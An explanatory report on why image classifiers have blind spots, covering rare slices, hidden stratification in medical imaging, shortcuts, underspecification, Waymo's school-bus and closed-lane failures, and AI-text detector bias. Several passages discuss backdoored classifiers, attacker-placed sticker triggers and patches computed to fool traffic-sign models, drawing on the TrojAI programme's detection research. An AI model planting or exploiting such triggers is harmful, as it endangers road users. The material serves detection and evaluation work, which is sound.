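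Near-duplicates of training images cause a different problem, because a network can get them right from memory. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 891 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, had duplicates in the training set. A standard network misclassified 2.9% of these, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set. These figures imply an error rate of about 28.4% on the remaining images.

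The effect is usually smaller for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues used a broader definition of a near-duplicate and counted about 800 in the test set, or 8%. They calculated that a model with 93% overall accuracy would lose only 0.6 percentage points if those images were removed.

### Many slices, each too rare to sample

Stickers are only one rare condition among many. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual stop sign, each making up one in 100,000 signs, and the classifier fails on all of them. Together, these failures lower its accuracy by one percentage point. A random test set of 10,000 images would contain about 100 such signs, so the overall score would reflect the loss quite well. But the test set would include only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds, and nearly all of those would appear only once. The test would miss most of the faults, and the rest would look like scattered errors.

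Targeted sampling doesn't scale well to this case. At 138 examples per kind, the testers would need 138,000 labelled images to cover all 1,000 kinds, and they would first have to think of every kind. *meval* (2025), a set of statistical tools for comparing a model's performance across groups, warns that the number of groups grows very quickly when several attributes are combined, and that some groups become very small. For example, twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as snow, glare or a sticker, give more than a million combinations.

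*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that this combination of rare dangerous events and an enormous variety of situations is the root of the safety problem for self-driving cars. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) considers it impossible to anticipate every rare case. Yet ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires developers to determine how much these cases add to the remaining risk. The problem is somewhat smaller than the number of combinations suggests, because a classifier can correctly handle many rare inputs that did not appear during development.

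### Is a failure that is too rare to sample too rare to matter?

A developer might reply, with some justification, that a failure this rare can't do much harm. If 0.1% of a million stop signs have stickers, the example classifier misreads all 1,000 of those and 9,990 plain ones. If every error did the same damage, working on the plain signs would be a better use of time.

A slice too rare to appear in a test can still cause many failures if people use the classifier often enough. If a test set of n images contains no example of a slice, the slice's share could still be as high as 3/n, which allows up to 3N/n failures over N signs in use. If 100,000 cars each pass ten stop signs a day, a slice missing from a 10,000-image test set could still cause up to 300 failures a day.

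The mismatch is larger for language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. They instead measure how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even if it hasn't produced one yet, and extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

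This depends on the test containing near misses, and on the queries in deployment coming from the same distribution as the test. A backdoored classifier might produce no near misses on plain signs.

Errors also differ in severity, which accuracy does not measure. Iowa State University warns that vandalism of stop and yield signs in particular makes serious collisions more likely, even with human drivers. Because a sticker can cause the same error in every frame, the 1,000 errors on stickered signs could be more dangerous than the 9,990 others. Both kinds of error would probably be tolerable in a program that sorts holiday photographs.

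Where failures can kill many people, the tolerable failure rate is far too low to measure by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, whose target can be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testing one such system would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

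The objection fails against an attacker because it depends on the shares w_k coming from ordinary traffic, where stickers turn up by chance. Someone who has planted a backdoor can put the sticker that triggers it on a particular sign on a particular day. For the cars that pass that sign, the share of stickered signs is 100% and the classifier's accuracy is 0%.

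## Why do classifiers that nobody tampered with have blind spots?

Ordinary training can leave a classifier with blind spots much like the planted ones. The training set may contain too few stop signs with stickers, or those signs may be mislabeled. It may contain an incidental feature that predicts the label as well as the sign itself does. Or many rules may fit the data equally well, and training settles on one more or less by chance.

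### Too few examples

Each training image adds one term to the sum that training minimises. If 40 images out of 40,000 show a sign with a sticker, they supply 0.1% of the terms, so getting them right lowers the sum only slightly. A large network can still memorise those 40 images, but that may not help it recognise a sign with a different sticker in a different place. A planted trigger is easier to learn from a few examples because it looks much the same every time.

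In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues measured how a class's rarity in training affects accuracy on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. They trained a network to name only the group, such as marine mammals, and then checked its accuracy on each class. When they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training set, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the whole group fell only from 69% to 65%. Doing the same with mountains lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points on mountains and by five on their group.

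Rarity only partly explains these blind spots. Although every class in the original data has the same number of images, the weakest class in a group could trail the group's average accuracy by more than 30 points. To check whether this was chance, the researchers shuffled the class names at random within each group. The variance in accuracy between classes fell by 66% on average, so most of it came from real differences between the classes.

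### Coarse and wrong labels

The label "stop sign" covers clean signs, snowy signs and signs with stickers. Unless someone records which kind each image shows, nobody can measure a classifier's accuracy on each kind. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subsets that affect how a model trains or performs. They focus on medicine, where a label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different, and the serious variants are often rare. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, describes the same problem with labels that record only whether a tissue slide contains cancer. A model trained on these labels may do well on the common kind of cancer but systematically fail on rare or aggressive variants.

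Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to measure the problem. In schema completion, experts write a fuller list of subclasses in advance and label the test images accordingly. This can reveal failures only on subclasses they thought of. In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This requires less labelling, but it depends on the expert noticing the pattern, and they may well overlook a very rare one. In algorithmic measurement, a program sorts the test images into clusters and picks out the clusters with many errors. This works only if the failing subclass forms a separate cluster in the features the program uses, and a person still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common.

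They applied schema completion to a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The network's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.994, which means it had a 99.4% chance of scoring a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The network detected 98.1% of the 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist had classed as subtle and 91.1% of the 81 "cervical" fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Rarity does not fully explain these lower rates, because the network detected 95.7% of the rarest type, though that figure is rough because there were only 29 cases.

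Wrong labels did more damage in MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays that radiologists had marked "normal" or "abnormal" during their usual work. Another radiologist reviewed the images and found that the original labels had marked 92% of fractures as abnormal but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. Training on these labels teaches a network that many worn joints are normal. The network's AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative disease. For metal implants it was 0.98, although implants were rarer than fractures and had less accurate labels. Metal is very bright on an X-ray, so a feature that is easy to see can make up for few examples and poor labels.

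The reverse also seems to hold for subtle findings. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, found that a model was more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue is pulled out of shape, even after the researchers allowed for breast density, race and age. This check is necessary because slices of the data overlap, so an apparent weakness on one group of patients may really be a weakness on a finding common in that group.

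### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it in the world. The chest drain is probably the best-known medical example. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly or fully collapses. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The tube is conspicuous on an X-ray, while the edge of the collapsed lung can be faint, so a network can reduce its training error a good deal by learning that a tube means pneumothorax.

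Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this through an error audit, in which a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of an existing network trained on CXR-14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Many of the pneumothoraces the network missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then checked the pneumothorax cases in the test set and labelled 80% of them as having a visible drain.

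| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The AUC is 22% higher for patients with a drain than for those without one. This is in line with the abstract, which reports relative gaps of over 20% on clinically important subsets (the introduction says "up to 20%"). Patients without a drain need the network most, because a drain means a doctor has already found the problem. The overall score did not show this gap, since four out of five pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain.

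Part of the gap may exist because small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see. Radiologists often miss them, so even a network that didn't rely on drains would probably do worse on these cases.

The researchers also tried clustering the test images by the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax images in the cluster with many errors and in 84% of those in the cluster with few, so this simple method would have given a strong hint. On MURA it gave almost no hint, because metal implants appeared in 29% of the images in one cluster and 26% in the other.

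A sign detector trained on whole street scenes could learn a similar shortcut, because most stop signs stand on poles at junctions. It would then do worse on a stop sign attached to a school bus, and a test set of photographs from ordinary junctions would not show this weakness.

### A pneumothorax detector without the gap

A later study, *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021), found no such weakness in Annalise CXR, a commercial product that detects 124 findings on chest X-rays. Three specialist radiologists labelled 2,557 examinations from Australia and the United States for simple pneumothorax and for tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form that pushes the organs in the chest to one side. They also labelled drains, fractures and air under the skin. Another doctor recorded whether each patient was upright. The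 researchers treated a difference in AUC of more than 0.05 between a subgroup and the full test set as clinically important.

No subgroup came close to that. The AUC over the full test set was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax. Without a drain, it was slightly higher, at 0.986 and 0.998. The largest drop was to 0.968, for simple pneumothorax in patients who were not upright.

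Seah and colleagues credit the detailed labels. Drains were among the 124 findings the network learned to report separately, whereas CXR-14 had no label for them. Of the four subgroup features, only the patient's position was missing from the training labels, and it produced the largest drop. That fits their explanation, but a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. They did not train a second network without the detailed labels, so the study cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of a generally better model.

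The test images also came from the same population as the training images, and only 65 simple and 39 tension pneumothoraces had no drain. Annalise.ai, which makes the product, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner was one of the other two and declared no competing interests. The result makes it quite credible that developers can avoid a particular blind spot once they know about it, but it provides little evidence about subgroups that nobody labelled, which may be the important ones in medicine. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), on missing patient records in medical imaging, notes that the failures that matter to doctors do not always correspond to the information developers have.

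### Many rules with the same score

Suppose every stop sign in a training set is a red octagon with the word STOP on it, and no other sign has any of these features. A network could recognise stop signs by the outline, the colour or the letters. All three rules would fit the training images equally well and get the same score on a test of ordinary signs. But a sticker over the letters would defeat only a network that relied on the letters, and faded paint would defeat only one that relied on the colour.

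D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Those models may behave differently on other inputs, so one network may have a blind spot that another lacks, even though both have the same design and saw the same data. Relying on the chest drain, by contrast, improves accuracy on the hospital's own test images, so two networks trained in the same way should both do it.

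They illustrate the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. In the early days, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows in proportion to

e^((β − 1/D)·t)

where β is the transmission rate, D is how long people stay infectious and t is time. Early case counts reveal only the difference β − 1/D. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does β = 0.4 with D = 10 days. Both fit the early data perfectly. But in the first case the epidemic peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once, and in the second with about 40%. A program that fits the curve will return one pair or the other depending on where its search began.

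To see whether this happens in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets random choices such as the starting parameters. Their accuracy on the ordinary test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, their accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test set did not reliably predict how it would compare with the other copies on the pixelated images.

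All 50 copies did badly on the pixelated images, so underspecification explains the differences between them but not the large drop in accuracy they shared. The spread also depended on the kind of damage, and was only 0.3 points when the researchers changed the brightness instead. A larger model that had first trained on far more images showed the same effect. Thirty versions of it averaged 86.2% on ordinary images, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation rose to 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast.

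Medical classifiers behaved similarly. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a camera type that wasn't in the training data than on the usual test set. Copies of a skin condition classifier also varied in how much their accuracy differed between skin types, though for most skin types the variation could have been sampling noise.

How much a model relies on a shortcut can depend on chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and measured how strongly each version linked professions with men or women. The correlation between those links and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while performance on the task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A sign classifier retrained with the same method as before may therefore have different blind spots from the old version.

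### Subsets on which better models do worse

When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, the models' accuracy fell but their ranking barely changed. Researchers have found on many data sets that models that score higher on data like the training set also score higher on data from a new setting, a pattern they call accuracy on the line. Many took this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are uncommon. If a shortcut helped on familiar data and hurt elsewhere, the models that used it most should rank higher on familiar data and lower on new data.

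Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the pattern is often a product of averaging. Their method, OODSelect, searches the data from the new setting for a subset on which the trend reverses. They first train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data and record which images from the new setting each one gets right. Let a be the list of the models' accuracies on familiar data, and let Z be a table in which Z_ij is 1 if model i classifies image j correctly and 0 otherwise. The method looks for a selection s, with s_j equal to 1 for each chosen image and 0 for the rest, that solves

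minimise corr(a, Z·s/S), with exactly S images chosen

where Z·s/S is the list of the models' accuracies on the chosen images, and corr is the correlation between the two lists (after a standard rescaling of the accuracies). There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The program therefore lets each s_j take any value between 0 and 1, adjusts the values step by step to lower the correlation, and adds a penalty if the total strays from S. The researchers then check the correlation on models that played no part in the selection.

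They count the trend as reversed if the correlation is below −0.3. The largest subsets they found varied a lot in size.

| Data set | Examples from the new setting | Largest subset with a reversed trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (any finding or none) | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 (tumour tissue) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
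| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 (tumour tissue) | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wild animals) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects in different art styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000.

To test whether the method simply collects difficult or mislabelled images, Salaudeen and colleagues picked the images that most models got wrong. On those images the correlation was close to zero, because good and bad models fail on them alike. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The reversed trend therefore requires images on which the weaker models do comparatively well, as one would expect if the stronger models had learned something that misleads them there. The result also held, though less strongly, when the models used to select the images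 and those used to check the trend had entirely different designs.

A subset of this kind may not be a blind spot in the sense of a slice that people can describe. In Terra Incognita, a collection of images from automatic wildlife cameras, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the rejected ones showed bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. Elsewhere it was harder to tell what the selected examples had in common. When the researchers had AI models describe the differences, the descriptions were inconsistent. A reversed trend also doesn't mean low accuracy, since every model still did better than chance on the selected tumour images. But the study does give reason to doubt that the model with the best test score will also have the fewest blind spots.

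### Natural counterparts of backdoors

A shortcut can work much like a trigger, since adding the feature changes the answer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls such weaknesses in clean models "natural trojans". It is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme that mainly aimed to detect planted backdoors. The programme belonged to IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

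One example is a classifier that labels buildings in satellite images. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases seldom do, so the classifier may learn that a soccer field means a school. It would then mislabel a base that has one. An army that knew this could hide a base by building a soccer field there, without tampering with the training data.

The researchers tested the general idea on a classifier trained on more than a million satellite images from over 200 countries. It had about 60 classes and an accuracy of 67%. For each class, they compared the error rate p on n images with some property to the error rate p′ on the n′ images without it, using

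z = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where p\* is the error rate on both sets together. The score z expresses the difference in standard errors, and values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison. For military facilities, images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 had an error rate that differed from the rest by 14.3 standard errors.

That figure is the most extreme from a search over many time windows, so it looks more impressive than the result of a single planned comparison would. Still, chance could hardly produce a z of 14.3. But z also grows with the number of images, so it doesn't show by itself how large the difference was. If the error rate were 30%, with 1,000 images inside the window and 9,000 outside, a z of 14.3 would mean a gap of about 22 percentage points. With ten times as many images, the gap would be about seven points. The hour may also not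 be the cause. The analysis assumes that properties such as the hour, shadows and the part of the world in the picture are independent of each other, so the hour may stand in for one of the others. Reese and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

Another of their experiments is closer to the case of a stop sign with a sticker. For both clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers, they computed patches that covered 5 to 15% of a sign and were meant to change the classifier's answer. Many patches worked some of the time, about as often on clean models as on backdoored ones. After the researchers excluded patches that reproduced a planted trigger, none of the rest worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

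They also tried small patches that hadn't been computed to fool the classifiers. In almost all tests, random noise or a miniature of an unfamiliar sign changed the answer less than 10% of the time. Plain black patches changed it more often for some models, so a piece of black tape could be a problem for a few of these classifiers, even though nobody had trained them to react to it.

### Do current vision-language models share the problem?

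Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have learned from far more varied images than a sign classifier has. Any coincidence in one part of such a collection might therefore have plenty of counterexamples in another. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, using questions on which a common association points to the wrong answer. For example, a model may say that it is raining when a picture shows someone holding an umbrella in bright sunshine.

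The researchers began with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading association might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these. For each one, they generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature present.

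Random guessing would score 40.7% on the 124 original pictures, but the best of the 15 models tested scored only 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. This comparison exaggerates the weakness, especially for GPT-4o, because the original pictures were chosen from GPT-4o's mistakes. The generated pictures are a fairer test for models that played no part in the selection. One of these models, OpenAI's o3, correctly answered 50% of the questions on generated pictures with the misleading feature and 85% of the ordinary questions.

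When Yang and colleagues warned GPT-4o to look out for misleading features, its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16% to 42%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only two points.

These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones are much more capable, but work from 2026 suggests that the problem remains. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) examined 194 publicly available models from 16 families and found that making models bigger does not solve the problem. It also notes that people mostly choose a model by its overall score, assuming that a better model is also less prone to shortcuts. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports a related failure, in which models often describe an essential part of an object as visible after somebody has removed it from the picture.

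## What blind spots have come to light only in use?

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the chest-drain shortcut by examining existing data. People discover other failures only once a system is in use, sometimes because somebody happens to film one.

School buses in the United States carry a stop sign on a hinged arm. When the driver stops to let children on or off, red lights flash, the arm swings out, and traffic has to wait until it folds back. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how a driverless Waymo taxi failed to wait in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The car approached from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm.

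NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

### The count in Austin and the recall

In 2024, the school district in Austin, Texas, put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, a letter to Waymo dated 20 November 2025, the district's lawyers counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. During one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

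Five of the 19 passes came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. Waymo refused the district's demand to keep its cars off the road during the school run, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m.

On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The remedy was a software update that Waymo had already installed. The company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dates the installation to between 5 and 17 November, so some of the five late passes may have involved cars still running the old software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. It told Axios (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*) that it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

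### Incidents after the update

In early December the Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport, said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the count had reached 24. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March 2026.

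NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026, an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A recall query can lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the update failed. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

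The later incidents show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The school year had been running for about three months when the update was completed, and almost a year then passed before the new query. Even if the update had cut illegal passes from 1.5 a week to 0.75, most of them would have happened after it, because that period was much longer.

Waymo's record since March is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a car gets a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it, and schools were closed for the summer during part of that time.

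### Did the cars misread the bus?

A driverless car that passes a stopped school bus may have failed to recognise the bus, the lights or the stop arm, or it may have recognised all three and then made a bad decision. Only the first is a classifier's error. The car combines software that labels objects with software that predicts how they will move and chooses what to do, and a video from outside shows only what the car did.

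Waymo blames the second kind of error. Its cars are designed not to hold up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could conclude that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. By Waymo's account, the car had recognised the bus, and the fault was in the prediction.

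Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, doubts that this is the whole story. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he points out that in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down, so it can't have been waiting and then driven on. The dates also fit the explanation poorly. Waymo didn't install the August release widely until mid-September, and it dates the first known incident of this type to 22 September. But FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district's videos go back to the first week of classes in August, so at least some of the early passes probably had another cause.

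Hafezizadeh said the cars treated the bus like a stop sign. A driver at an ordinary stop sign stops, looks and goes, but a driver at a bus's stop arm has to stay stopped. If the rest of the software applied the ordinary rule, the car could break the law even when the classifier labeled the sign on the arm correctly. This is only one possible explanation, and it wouldn't account for the cars that never stopped.

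The best-documented incident happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a road with two lanes in each direction. While it waited, three other vehicles passed the bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and another vehicle followed it.

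The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, although the trade magazine *School Bus Fleet* headlined its story *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The assistant's answer was wrong, but the car's request for help suggests that its software hadn't determined whether the signals were on. Requesting help when uncertain is a sensible safeguard. It failed here, and a bystander's video could not have shown that failure.

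NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the additional information an investigator needs, including how its cars detect and classify stopped school buses, what part remote assistants play, and what each car's software computed during each incident. The number of passes that began with a misclassification is not public.

### How often does it happen?

NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate. Twenty-four illegal passes would be a failure rate of 24% in 100 encounters, but only 0.024% in 100,000. NHTSA's total count of incidents is confidential.

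Koopman tries to compare Waymo's violation rate with that of human drivers. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so its 24 violations come to 12 per 100 cars. Human drivers committed about 7,000 violations, which he divides by some 700,000 residents to get roughly 1 per 100 residents. About 98% of the people who received a ticket did not get a second one that semester.

This overstates the difference, because a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day. NHTSA's figures for October 2025 were about 2,000 vehicles and two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles per vehicle. A typical American car covers a little over 200 miles a week. Adjusted for mileage, Waymo's cars would be closer to three times as bad as human drivers than twelve times. This is still a rough guess, because some of those miles are driven late at night, when no school buses are running.

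Austin could count the illegal passes because every bus had a camera. A district without cameras might have had just as many and no record of them, which is why Koopman suspects that the known cases are a small part of the total.

### Waymo's crash record

None of this contradicts Waymo's overall safety figures. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the areas where it operates. This is the company's own analysis, but the difference is large.

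An average can hide a failure because it is rare, but the 95% figure also leaves out illegal passes of school buses unless they cause a crash. If Waymo's cars had passed every stopped school bus they met without hitting anyone, the figure would be the same. It is good evidence that the cars crash less than human drivers do, but it doesn't measure whether they wait for school buses.

When people asked about the buses in December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, nevertheless cited the company's record of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, though he added that its behaviour "should be better". Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in each situation, and that a good record elsewhere doesn't excuse breaking a clear rule.

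If Waymo's crash figures are right, taking its cars off the road for eight hours every school day would put some passengers into human-driven cars, which crash more often. But Koopman suggests that the cars could instead avoid scheduled bus stops at the relevant times, or treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off.

### Closed lanes and police hand signals

Waymo's cars have also had repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 vehicles and took them off freeways. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, reports that the recall followed 13 incidents at construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May.

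The problem recurred after the cars returned to freeways. Rivers lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, when three cars drove into an active construction zone. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these eleven incidents. On 10 November, another car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. The resulting recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet.

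A second recall, filed the same day for the same number of vehicles, concerns cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand. Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

Cones across a lane and an officer with a raised palm are unusual but legitimate inputs, and most drivers would know what to do. As with the buses, we can't tell from the reports whether the software misread the scene or read it correctly and chose the wrong action. The reports also don't include how many closed lanes the cars handled well, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the eleven incidents in six weeks.

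### Text detectors and non-native writers

Both gaps are easier to close when researchers can run the classifier themselves on inputs whose correct labels they know. Researchers did this with AI-text detectors, which classify writing as human or machine-written. Schools use these detectors to catch cheating, so a wrong label can lead a school to accuse a student who did the work.

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers*, tested seven popular detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education forum. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, against about 5% of the American ones. All seven mislabelled the same 18 TOEFL essays.

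The researchers traced much of this to perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n words it is

exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln p(w_i | w_1 … w_(i−1)))

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word w_i after seeing the words before it. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing has low perplexity, and many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of a machine. People writing in a second language also tend to use common words. Low perplexity is therefore a shortcut, and it fails for them in particular.

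The two sets of essays differ in other ways besides the writers' first language, such as the writers' ages and the topics. To test the explanation, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with richer vocabulary, and the share labelled as machine-written fell to 11.6%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share labelled as machine-written rose to more than half. The detectors were more likely to clear a learner's essay after a machine had edited it. Ninety-one essays from one forum are a small sample, and the rate for other learners could be quite different, but the rewriting experiment is much stronger evidence about the cause than a collection of student complaints would have been.

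OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy, but other detectors have improved a good deal. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on almost 2,000 human texts and on machine-written counterparts. The best of them, Pangram, flagged almost none of the longer human texts as machine-written. The 61.3% figure is therefore out of date as a description of the best detectors in 2026. But the human texts in the newer test were things like news articles, product reviews and résumés, so Pangram's low error rate may not hold for essays by people who are still learning English.

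## How can the errors in labelled data be grouped into blind spots?

If someone has recorded which stop signs in a test set have stickers, a developer can find a blind spot by comparing the classifier's error rates on signs with and without them. The same comparison works for snow, darkness or any other recorded attribute. But most image collections have few such records.

Slice discovery is the search for weak slices without such records, using only the classifier and a set of correctly labelled images. The algorithm turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that similar images have similar numbers. It then groups the vectors, usually also using some information about the classifier's errors, and ranks the groups so that a person can look at the worst ones first.

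### From stop-sign images to a ranked list

PlaneSpot, a method from Plumb and colleagues, is one of the simpler algorithms and handles one class at a time. Say a developer has 200 test images of stop signs, and the classifier misreads 18 of them.

A neural network processes an image in layers, and the last layer before the final scores holds a few hundred numbers. PlaneSpot records these numbers for each image. The numbers reflect the features the network has learned to detect, so two signs with stickers may well have similar numbers even though no label mentions stickers.

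Next, PlaneSpot uses a program called scvis, which is designed to keep similar images close together, to turn each vector into a point on a two-dimensional map. It then rescales the map so that both coordinates run from 0 to 1. Grouping points is usually easier in two dimensions than in many. In one set of trials, PlaneSpot found 85% of the blind spots when it used two dimensions and 53% when it used 16.

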